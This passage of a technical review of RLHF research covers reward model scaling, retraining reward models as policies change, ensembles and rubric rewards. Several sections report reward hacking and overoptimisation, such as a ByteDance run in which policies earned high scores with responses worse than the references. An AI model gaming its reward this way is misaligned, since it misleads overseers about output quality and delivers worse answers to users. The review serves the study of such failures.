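The most effective remedy was to prompt the policy for wrong solutions and include two in each group of eight. The imaginary zeros also gave every correct solution a positive advantage, but they didn't show what a mistake looks like, and the larger policy did worse with them than with ordinary GRPO. A bonus for unusual solutions restored differences between scores but lowered both results. As with MetaRM, spreading out the scores helped only when the differences reflected something worth learning. Adding the reward-model score improved on ordinary GRPO for both policies, but using it to choose among correct solutions makes training depend again on how well a learned model ranks good responses.

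## Whether RLHF stops improving with scale

Two studies in 2024 reported that RLHF soon reaches a plateau. If so, it differs from pretraining, where a language model learns to predict text and where larger models and more data have brought predictable gains. But developers can scale up the reward model, the policy, the preference data, the number of responses per prompt or the length of training, and a plateau from scaling one doesn't imply a plateau from scaling the others.

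### Better starting models

In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) varied the quality of the starting policy and the reward model used in RLHF. They trained ten policies from Llama 2 7B on up to 10,000 example answers from StackExchange, and ten reward models on up to 100,000 comparisons. They then ran PPO on every pairing and had GPT-4 grade the resulting policies' answers to 1,000 questions. Better starting policies and better reward models generally gave better results up to a threshold, beyond which improving either one made no further difference.

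To find out why, the researchers collected pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, one from their best policy and one from their fifth best. Human annotators chose the better response in each pair without knowing which policy had produced it. The best reward model disagreed with the annotators on 35% of the pairs according to the paper's abstract, but about 40% according to its main text. An appendix gives an agreement rate of 60.5%, which supports the higher figure. Larger models didn't help. Agreement was 60.7% with 13 billion parameters and 60.4% with 70 billion.

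Lu and colleagues conclude that the reward model handles standard comparisons well but struggles with the policy's own responses, though their figures suggest a smaller difference. The 7-billion-parameter reward model was right on only 66.1% of standard comparisons (a figure the appendix labels as the policy's score, apparently by mistake), and its accuracy on the policy's responses was less than six points lower. The paper doesn't report how often its annotators agreed with one another, so some of the 40% error rate on the policy's responses may reflect disagreement that no reward model could remove.

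Removing prompts provided better evidence of a poor fit between the two models. When the researchers dropped the prompts on which the reward model and the annotators disagreed, the final policy improved significantly. To avoid the need for human labels, they then devised an automatic measure, SEAM, which collects 30 bad answers to each prompt and estimates

risk = sum over bad answers of (chance that the policy writes the answer × how far the reward model scores it above a good answer)

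Removing the riskiest 20% of prompts improved results by 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. The most effective version had GPT-4 write the bad answers. With the riskiest prompts removed, results also kept improving for somewhat longer as the starting models got better, so the plateau depended partly on the choice of prompts. The runs were short, at 200 PPO steps with a batch size of 32, so it is unclear what longer training would have done.

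### More computing power for training

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues scaled up the reinforcement learning stage itself. They trained policies with 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters, mostly on a mixture of chat, mathematics and programming. The table shows PPO results for the 9-billion-parameter policy on tests of mathematics (MATH and GSM8K), science (GPQA), programming (LiveCodeBench) and general knowledge (MMLU).

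| Reward model and responses per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 9B, 4 responses | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 9B, 16 responses | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32B, 4 responses | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 32B, 16 responses | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

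With the smaller reward model and four responses per prompt, the average score across the five tests rose by only 1.6 points. This average understates the effect, because MMLU mostly tests knowledge from pretraining and the policy already scored 85% on GSM8K, which left less room for improvement. On the other three tests, training with the larger reward model added 3.3 to 5.3 points.

Sampling four responses per prompt instead of one gave most of the benefit of extra sampling. Going from four to 16 raised the average by another 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger. Using the larger reward model helped more, adding 1.2 points at four responses per prompt. Longer training helped least. The reward kept rising over more than 200,000 prompts, but most of the improvement on reasoning tests came early.

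Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench fell from 4.4 points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest. Hou and colleagues treat this as a concerning sign for RLHF. But the largest policy had 200 billion parameters, six times as many as its reward model, and a policy that size normally starts with higher scores, which leaves it less to gain.

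For general chat, scaling sometimes made results worse. On AlignBench, a Chinese-language test of how well responses suit users, the smaller reward model produced the better policy, and sampling 16 responses per prompt lowered the score. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have learned the noise in people's preferences.

### More prompts

Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) found that adding 5 million new prompts to an original 1 million did not improve the policy (*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Its performance peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined.

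The reward model in this experiment compared each response with a reference answer, and a score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good. The policy scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts. This was suspicious, because the references were either known correct answers or the best of many samples. When the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found many cases of reward hacking in which the response was worse than the reference. The hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores.

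They therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, and trained on programming and mathematics before adding other tasks. Compared with PPO on the original prompts, this raised automated test scores by 1.1 to 1.4 points for both policy sizes, about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. Human evaluators' scores for the larger policy rose from 64.4 to 67.6. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results, so adding prompts helped only when the reward model could score the responses accurately.

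How long training kept improving test scores also depended on the source of the reward. On tasks where a program checked the answer, scores rose throughout the run. They rose for about 2,800 steps when a reward model compared responses with a correct answer, and for about 2,100 when it had no correct answer. Shen and colleagues also found that without a correct answer, the reward model gave clearly different scores only to responses whose wording differed a lot. With one, it could separate similar responses too. Small differences between scores may therefore have contributed to the earlier peak.

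### More comparisons

Extra preference data improves a reward model at some tasks more than others. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, a project at Alibaba, trained reward models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers. They counted the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. The effect of more data depended on what they tested:

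- Spotting flawed responses, such as ones with planted errors or off-topic content: models of every size improved steadily.
- Recognising correct answers in mathematics, programming and other subjects: the 72-billion-parameter model improved on every test, the 7-billion-parameter one on only some, and the smallest on none.
- Predicting preferences where no answer is correct: no model kept improving, and some got worse.

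Style explains part of the last result. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy rose on the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer and stayed about the same on the others. The reward models also relied on length and formatting more than people did at first, but larger models and more data reduced this reliance. Some of the length bias that policies exploit therefore comes from too little reward model training.

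However, many preference tests reward style, so a reward model that gives style less weight can score lower. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on human-labelled tests. More data still brought no improvement, and they could not fully explain why. For such preferences, they recommend better annotation over more data. This is plausible because people's tastes differ, and votes from one community may not match choices from another.

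Annotation can improve without people labelling every pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* extended a set of human-checked comparisons to tens of millions of pairs. A language model, guided by examples that people had verified, relabelled pairs where the current reward model disagreed with the recorded choice. Even with good labels, gains come slowly if the √log M law that Aouad and colleagues proposed is right.

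### Reward models that write before they score

An ordinary reward model computes its score in a single pass. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgment as text, often after reasoning about the responses. This lets developers use more computing power for each judgment, as well as for training.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model, DeepSeek-GRM. The model writes principles suited to the prompt, uses them to criticise each response, and grades it from 1 to 10. Repeating this and adding up the grades makes the score more accurate. It also makes the score finer, since the total of 32 grades can be any whole number from 32 to 320 rather than one of only ten values.

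The model's average on a set of reward model benchmarks rose from 67.9 with one judgment to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. Using a second model to filter out poor judgments raised the 32-judgment average to 72.8. On one benchmark, 32 judgments from the first model did about as well as a 671-billion-parameter version. But a scalar reward model trained from the same base recognised correct answers to checkable questions more accurately (66.7% against at most 63.2%). Liu and colleagues did not use the model to train a policy, leaving that for future work.

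NVIDIA has since used a model of this kind in training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a 235-billion-parameter reward model that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them. NVIDIA also adjusts the rewards for length and adds a bonus for good, concise responses, so it evidently doesn't rely on the reasoning alone to prevent padding.

Training against a more accurate judge can still produce a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained policies with up to 8 billion parameters to write stories. Their judges had between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, and either named the better story immediately or reasoned first. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes served as the gold standard.

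On a fixed set of human-written stories, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately, at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced policies with a higher peak gold rating. The average gap across all eight was 126 Elo points, so the higher-rated policy would win about 67% of direct comparisons.

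Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold judge answered without reasoning first, so it may have shared some preferences with the judges that did the same. When a different model compared the resulting stories in two of the settings, it preferred those from the non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to favor either kind of judge.

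Larger judges helped, even when they were bigger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter quick judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the average of the policy's five best ratings by 163 points. Among the judges that reasoned, however, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

When a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge supplied the rewards, larger policies also started to decline sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320, while the two smallest peaked near the end of the 460 steps. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that policies of two sizes peaked at about the same KL divergence. The results could be compatible, because a larger policy may reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps.

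High ratings also hid a loss of variety. In one setting with a quick judge, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. The gold judge compares individual stories, so it cannot penalise a policy for repeating itself across prompts. Raychev and colleagues therefore describe the result as an improvement in preference ratings, not in diversity.

### Why progress levels off

Weak reward models explain much of the evidence that RLHF stops improving with scale. Hou and colleagues gained more from a larger reward model than from further sampling, and saw the reward rise while test results stayed flat. ByteDance's run is especially informative because the same policy kept improving on tasks with checked answers after it had started to get worse at others. A general limit on what reinforcement learning can teach would have affected both kinds of task.

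The training algorithms also leave some of the available gain unused. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, using the reward models to pick the best of several responses improved results on reasoning tasks considerably more than PPO did. Shen and colleagues found that RLHF only matched picking the best of five responses from the starting policy. Best-of-5 sampling moves a policy by at most 0.8 nats, so thousands of training steps achieved no more than a small, well-chosen change to the policy could have. The comparison slightly favors sampling, which generates several answers for every question while a trained policy generates one. Switching between PPO and GRPO made little difference, with their averages within 0.3 points of each other in each of Hou and colleagues' settings.

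Saturated benchmarks can make improvement look smaller than it is. Wang and colleagues trained a policy with GRPO using two 72-billion-parameter reward models, only one of which was first trained on the 15 million StackExchange pairs. The table shows the results on some of Alibaba's internal tests and three public ones.

| Test | Without the StackExchange pairs | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (internal) | 56.63 | 64.51 |
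| Instruction following (internal) | 61.19 | 66.22 |
| Creative writing (internal) | 73.52 | 78.07 |
| Arena Hard | 91.06 | 93.13 |
| AlpacaEval | 90.90 | 91.04 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 8.56 | 8.62 |

Judged only by AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, the better reward model appears to have hardly helped. The choice of benchmark can also change where scaling appears to stop helping. When the largest WorldPM model picked the best of 256 responses, AlpacaEval results peaked after 600,000 training pairs, while Arena Hard results improved until 10 million. Arena Hard's instructions to its AI judge favour concise answers, while AlpacaEval's judge simply picks the best output, which favours longer ones. But benchmark saturation can't explain Hou and colleagues' plateau, because their policy still failed about half of MATH and three-quarters of LiveCodeBench.

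A stronger policy may gain less from RLHF simply because it has less left to learn. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model called POLAR to recognise whether two responses came from the same policy, then fine-tuned it on human rankings. POLAR scores a response by how closely it resembles a reference answer. Training with POLAR raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on 20 benchmarks from 47.36% to 56.33%, and Qwen2.5 32B's from 64.49% to 70.47%. The larger policy gained about three percentage points less, but both policies closed about 17% of the gap between their original score and 100%. The two policies come from different model families, and the reference answers provide information that ordinary RLHF lacks, so this is only a hint that Hou and colleagues' result could have a harmless explanation.

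Some plateaus come from an overlooked setting. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes mathematics training in which a program checked the answers, so the reward was accurate. Accuracy reached 99% on easy competition problems but stuck below 30% on hard ones. Raising the limit on response length from 32,000 to 40,000 tokens lifted accuracy on the hard problems to 40%.

None of these studies found a point at which RLHF as a whole stops improving. Larger reward models and carefully chosen prompts both raised the limits reported in 2024. Progress is best documented on tasks with right or wrong answers. Progress in taste and style is harder to establish because the tests use different standards for what counts as better, but the gain in creative writing on Alibaba's internal test suggests that some is possible.

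### What developers publish

Leading developers disclose little that would settle the question. Hou and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had not said how it trained o1, and that Meta's account of Llama 3 described only DPO. Alibaba and ByteDance have published more, but when Alibaba trained a policy with its WorldPM reward model, the policy improved most on internal tests that outsiders can't run. NVIDIA names its preference datasets and its reward model. Anthropic and OpenAI both published scaling experiments in 2022, but no comparable measurements for the current Claude or GPT models appear to be public. The largest policy in the studies above had 200 billion parameters and dates from 2024.

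## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Most of the scaling experiments used the same reward model throughout training, although the policy it scored kept changing. Developers can instead update the reward model during training by reusing old comparisons or collecting new ones.

### Why a fixed reward model goes out of date

The usual explanation for the loss of accuracy is distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it later has to judge. It rests on three premises:

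- Developers fit the reward model to responses from one policy, usually the starting policy.
- The reward model can't match human judgment on every possible response.
- Training moves the policy towards responses that the starting policy rarely gave.

Suppose people like answers of about 400 words best, and a reward model can only score an answer by multiplying its length by a weight. The starting policy writes 100 to 300 words, so people prefer the longer of any two answers and the fitted weight is positive. Training then lengthens the answers to between 400 and 600 words, and people now prefer the shorter of any two. The right weight for these answers is negative, but the reward model still rewards length. More comparisons from the starting policy would only make the positive weight more certain.

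*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states this in general terms. Let θ₀ be the reward model's best parameters for the starting policy's responses, and θ* its best parameters for the current policy's responses. Then

loss of θ₀ on current responses ≥ loss of θ* on current responses

Unlimited data from the starting policy would lead to θ₀ rather than θ*. The inequality follows from the definition of θ* and leaves open how large the gap is. There is a gap only if the reward model can't match human judgment everywhere. A language model gives every response some probability, so unlimited data would eventually cover all of them, and if the reward model could match human judgment everywhere, θ₀ would be right for every later policy too. A second problem is that real datasets are limited and contain few examples of the responses that training will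 make common.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

The paper's remedy is importance weighting. It gives a comparison of responses A and B more influence if the current policy π is likelier than the starting policy π₀ to produce them:

weight = [π(A|x) × π(B|x)] / [π₀(A|x) × π₀(B|x)]

If training has made response A three times as likely and response B half as likely, the comparison between them gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The old label stays valid because a person's choice between two texts doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. With unlimited data and bounded weights, the reward model fitted to the weighted comparisons does as well as θ* on the current policy's responses.

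With limited data, a few comparisons can dominate the fit. Suppose A and B have 100 tokens each, and training has made every token 5% more likely. The comparison's weight is then 1.05^200, or about 17,000. If every token has become 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. To reduce this spread, the paper raises the weights to the power 0.001, which turns these two values into about 1.01 and 0.99.

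In the language model experiments, the researchers refitted the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. They also began measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting one. An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels and evaluated the results. The table shows how often the policy's responses beat reference answers.

| Task and policy | Fixed reward model | Two refits |
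|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others come from single runs. The method also raised the win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, replaced the gold model as labeller and judge. Refitting lengthened training by about a fifth.

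The weights probably account for only part of the improvement. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the old reward model reached 67.5%, about two-thirds of the gain. The rest could come from refitting the reward model, even without weights. Weights so close to 1 barely change the data, and the researchers reported no test of a reward model refitted without them. A two-dimensional toy problem, in which the researchers didn't flatten the weights, provides better evidence that they help. Three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum, while training on a fixed reward model stalled.

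### Collecting new comparisons

Reweighting can't supply judgments about responses the starting policy never produced, so developers need new labels for those. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies about once a week, using fresh human feedback on the latest policies. Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2 in successive rounds in 2023, and later used several rounds of sampling and DPO for Llama 3.

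These projects showed that repeated rounds were practical, but not which way of running them was best. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compared the options over four simulated rounds. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters answered 1,000 prompts, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the answers, and a new reward model with 70 million parameters learned from the labels.

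A reward model trained only on the latest round's comparisons prevented the worst failures, even though it had no more comparisons than the first reward model. Gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence with the first reward model but stayed positive with the later ones.

Pooling the comparisons from every round worked better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Part of the advantage came from having more data, since a fixed-size sample from all the rounds did only slightly better than using only the latest round's comparisons. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method.

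Results also depended on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable. Continuing from the latest policy was the worst, because a policy that had overoptimised badly seldom recovered, even with a better reward model. With this method, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady gains, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

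This seems to contradict the importance-weighting experiments, where continuing from the latest policy worked well. A likely reason is the KL penalty, whose coefficient was 0.0001 in the four-round study and at least 0.05 in the PPO experiments with reweighting. The reward scales may differ, but the weaker penalty probably let policies degrade much further before the reward model was updated. Restarting is safer, but it discards anything useful the policy had learned.

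### Updating after every batch

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) shortened the rounds to a single batch of 64 prompts in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy on choices simulated by a much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. After each batch, they updated both the policy and the smaller reward model learned from these choices.

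Earlier online methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse but also reduced performance. Asghari and colleagues prevented it by adding a small positive number, ε, to the training signal for each response:

signal for A = predicted chance that people prefer A to B − ½ + ε

If the predicted chance is 80%, the signals without ε are +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, they become +0.35 and −0.25. Training then reinforces the policy's own responses slightly more than it suppresses them. The evidence that this prevents collapse is experimental, and the paper contains no theory of why it works.

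They also chose which pairs of responses to label. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. The reward model had 100 extra heads, each trained to predict people's choices from the same underlying features. The researchers requested a label for the pair these heads disagreed on most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral".

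With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched a reward model and policy trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. This suggests that the slow, logarithmic returns found by Aouad and colleagues need not apply when developers choose comparisons as they learn. The paper also projects that a million choices with this method would match a billion with ordinary training. That projection is much weaker evidence, because it extends the curve for ordinary training to 5,000 times as many choices as the experiment included.

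### Reading the policy's internal states

Frequent human labelling is expensive, so some researchers have tried to update the reward model without it. MetaRM did this by widening the gaps between scores. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead gave the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes a response. In the paper's data, the hidden states of two responses were more alike when people had given both the same preference label.

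The R2M method adds a small component that extracts information from the policy's states and combines it with the reward model's own features. The original features get most of the weight early in training, and the policy's states get more later. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group and treats the higher-scoring one as preferred. It then adjusts only the new component and the final scoring layer, which keeps the extra computation low.

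R2M improved results with both reinforcement learning algorithms the researchers tried. With GRPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 29.5% to 35.6%. The win rate of a Pythia policy's summaries rose from 75.2% to 81.0%. The hidden states mattered, because replacing them with random noise in a similar experiment gave worse results than leaving the reward model unchanged.

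Huang and colleagues also found that late in training, the reward model often gave nearly identical scores to a group's responses. To counter this, they added a term to the loss that penalises the entropy (evenness) of the scores after converting them to probabilities. But the formula divides the scores by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, so the term rewards one response standing out from the rest and doesn't directly reward larger gaps between scores. Removing the term lowered the Llama policy's win rate by about two points in an experiment with another algorithm, so it seems to help in some way.

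The more serious objection is that the reward model is trained on labels it produces itself. If it overrates long answers, it will tend to label the longest answer as the best, and training on that label will reinforce the error. R2M's accuracy on held-out comparisons did rise, from 72.3% for the original reward model to between 77.4% and 78.6%. But as with MetaRM, those comparisons came from an existing dataset, so they don't test how well it ranked the current policy's responses.

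### When the policy shapes the reward model's data

Retraining the reward model on the policy's responses creates a feedback loop even when the labels are correct. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this loop can itself make training go wrong. Ordinary algorithms treat the reward model as fixed during each policy update, so they ignore how the policy's responses will change the reward model in the next round.

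They derive the missing part of the calculation:

effective reward = current score + effect of training on the response on future scores

Suppose the reward model gives 5 to a response that is worth 3. Training on an accurate label for that response will lower its score. In a simplified version of the method, the second term is proportional to

−(score − true quality) × sensitivity

Sensitivity measures how much the response's score changes when the reward model's parameters change. The correction term lowers the reward for overrated responses and raises it for underrated ones. Without this correction, a policy trained on the current score alone moves towards the overrated responses.

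Gauthier and colleagues use "alignment collapse" for a cycle in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining then reinforces them. Their informal explanation describes a milder process, which is easier to reconcile with correct labels. In this version, retraining fixes the error the policy was exploiting, but by then the policy has moved to other responses that the reward model scores inaccurately.

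The clearest examples come from toy problems. In one, the reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units, retrained on the latest 50 samples, and the policy never got close to the best solution. Either widening the layers to 256 units or keeping all the past data largely removed the problem, although keeping 500 samples wasn't consistently enough. These results fit both the premise that the reward model can't match human judgment everywhere and the earlier finding that pooled data work best. They also suggest that developers can avoid much of the problem without a new training method.

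The evidence from language models is thinner. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy for 500 steps and adjusted only the final layer of its reward model. Another language model then compared the resulting policies' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. A version of their correction that used the true preferences won 440 comparisons and lost 256 against ordinary retraining. Developers don't have the true preferences, so a practical version estimated the error from how the reward model's predictions had changed since its last update. It won 242 and lost 201, a margin that could be due to chance.

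Even the "true" preferences were a rough substitute for human ones, because they depended on the probability a small language model assigned to each response. The experiment therefore gives some support to the correction, but it doesn't show that collapse is common when developers retrain large reward models on human labels.

### Ensembles and unfamiliar responses

One way for a developer who can't relabel constantly to detect when a reward model is unreliable is to compare the scores of several models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, but varied the order of the data and the random starting values of the last layer. The five models should give similar scores to responses like those in the training data, because the data constrain those scores, but may give different scores to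 other responses.

They tested three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. The table applies these rules to three invented responses, with a penalty of half the variance.

| Response | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and good | 3 | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
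| Unfamiliar and poor | 1 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 3.6 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Poor, with a fault annotators missed | 1 | 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

The mean wrongly ranks the unfamiliar response above the good one, and the two cautious rules correct this. None of the three rules detects the error in the third response's score, because all five reward models learned the same mistake.

Coste and colleagues labelled the data with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They found no overoptimisation with either cautious rule when choosing the best of up to 12,500 samples, but the mean did overoptimise with the noisy labels. With PPO, the cautious rules prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's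 final performance.

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble works as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. Members that share a pretrained model and a dataset are likely to share many errors, so they can all overrate the responses where the policy has the most to exploit. Random label errors are easier for an ensemble to handle than systematic ones, because each member may fit them differently. Members trained on different rounds of data vary more, but in the four-round study, averaging the scores of small reward models was no better than using the newest one alone. With 160 million parameters, ensembles came close to the results of pooling all the data.

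The rules also require all members' scores to share a zero point. Otherwise, a member with a low arbitrary constant would always supply the lowest score. Asghari and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring disagreement about the probability that one response beats another, where the constant cancels. They also used the disagreement to choose what to label next, which can correct an error rather than only avoid it.

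### Errors that new labels repeat

New comparisons can restore the reward model's accuracy on responses like the current policy's, but only as far as people can judge those responses. Each label contains less information as the policy's responses become closer in quality. If people prefer one of two responses 60% of the time, about 100 judgments give a margin of error of ten points, enough to begin distinguishing the preference from a coin flip. A 52% preference requires about 2,400 judgments. A reward model can need fewer judgments per pair because it learns from many similar pairs, but each label still becomes less informative.

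Faults that annotators overlook, such as the convincing wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiments, are harder to correct because the same people will probably favour them again in the next round. The retrained reward model may then predict their choices very well and still reward those faults, and pooling data from more rounds would add more examples of them.

The simulated experiments can't reveal this problem, because the gold model's preferences count as correct by definition. Asghari and colleagues accept that comparisons will become too difficult for people as responses grow more complex. They suggest that an AI system could write a reason for preferring one response, and a person could then check that reason. They didn't test the idea, and it would help only if people could recognise a bad reason more reliably than a bad response.

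## Whether collapse causes saturation, and what separate scores change

New labels correct the score for the current policy's responses, but they still go into a single number. If squeezing many qualities into one number is what makes the score saturate, developers should keep the qualities apart instead. The argument for this view has four steps:

- A reward model merges several preference dimensions into one score and gives some of them too little weight.
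- Training improves the dimensions that are cheap to improve, until the policy's responses hardly differ on them.
- The differences that remain are on the dimensions with too little weight.
- The scores therefore bunch together, and the reward model ranks fewer pairs correctly.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a response's true quality is its style plus its correctness, which vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score is style plus some weight times correctness, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Training then makes nearly every response stylish, so the standard deviation of style falls to 0.1, while correctness varies as much as before.

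| Weight on correctness | Pairs ranked correctly before | Pairs ranked correctly after | Variance of scores before | Variance of scores after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 77% | 62% | 1.29 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 89% | 85% | 2.25 | 1.26 |

Both scores combine two qualities into one number, but only the score that underweights correctness loses much accuracy. If collapse causes saturation in this way, it does so because the weights are wrong, and a single score with the right weights would mostly avoid saturation.

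### Saturation without competing values

Saturation can happen even when a reward measures only one quality. Kim and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both ran into reward ceilings with programs that mark mathematics answers right or wrong. A learned score for a single quality can also lose accuracy as responses become more alike.

Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation, and Ono and colleagues found falling on-policy accuracy, in experiments where a gold reward model supplied a single consistent score. Neither problem therefore requires disagreement between people or values.

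But these experiments don't rule out uneven weights. A gold model may combine several qualities, and a proxy that copies it imperfectly could give one of them too little weight. ArmoRM, the gold reward that Razin and colleagues used, combines 19 separate ratings.

Merging scores can even delay saturation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a run in which a single accuracy reward collapsed while a reward with several components survived. Suppose a policy passes each of five independent tests 95% of the time. With one test, all eight responses in a group pass in 66% of groups, and those groups give GRPO no learning signal. When the five tests are summed, all eight responses pass every test in only 13% of groups. The benefit depends on the tests measuring different things. If the same responses pass or fail all five, the figure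 is still 66%.

### What reward models capture about each dimension

Whether real reward models neglect some dimensions depends partly on what they compute before the final score. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, MRMBench, to test this on six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They froze each reward model and used the features it computes for a response to train a simple classifier that predicts the response's grade on one dimension. The table shows the percentage of grades the classifier predicted correctly in the harder version of the test, which has three grades per dimension.

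| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 87.3 | 71.8 | 51.5 | 68.6 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 79.8 | 72.8 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| UltraRM-13B | 48.0 | 69.5 | 47.1 | 72.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 79.3 | 71.7 | 28.2 | 21.4 |

No reward model ranked high on all six dimensions, and none in the main results exceeded 51.5% on correctness. The classifier, like the reward model's last layer, uses a weighted sum of the features. If the classifier can't recover a response's correctness, the score probably can't reflect correctness well either. But even if the classifier can recover a quality, the score may not reflect it, because the last layer may give it almost no weight. Inconsistent grades in the data may also explain some of the low accuracy.

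MRMBench therefore supports the claim that reward models capture some dimensions poorly. But it uses a fixed set of responses, so it can't show whether those dimensions are the ones that matter late in training. Huo and colleagues trained policies with ten reward models and found a correlation above 0.8 between a reward model's accuracy on each dimension and the policy's win rate on that dimension. The reward models differed in the amount of training data and the size of the underlying model, so the better ones may simply have been better on every dimension.

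Huo and colleagues also used the features during PPO, skipping any response whose features were far from the typical features for every grade on all six dimensions. The policy's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they skipped the same number of responses at random. This suggests that scores are less reliable when they depend on something other than these six dimensions.

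### Rubric rewards

Researchers can follow separate qualities through training more easily when the reward comes from a rubric, a checklist of written criteria for a particular prompt. A language model acts as judge and decides whether a response meets each criterion. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of weights

Each verdict is 1 or 0. Developers use rubrics in fields such as medicine and writing, where no program can check the answer.

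In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and scientific questions. Three leading models then compared the trained policy with the original on several qualities, without using the rubric. The table shows the changes for medical questions, on a seven-point scale, when the stronger of two judges supplied the rewards.

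| Quality | Change after training |
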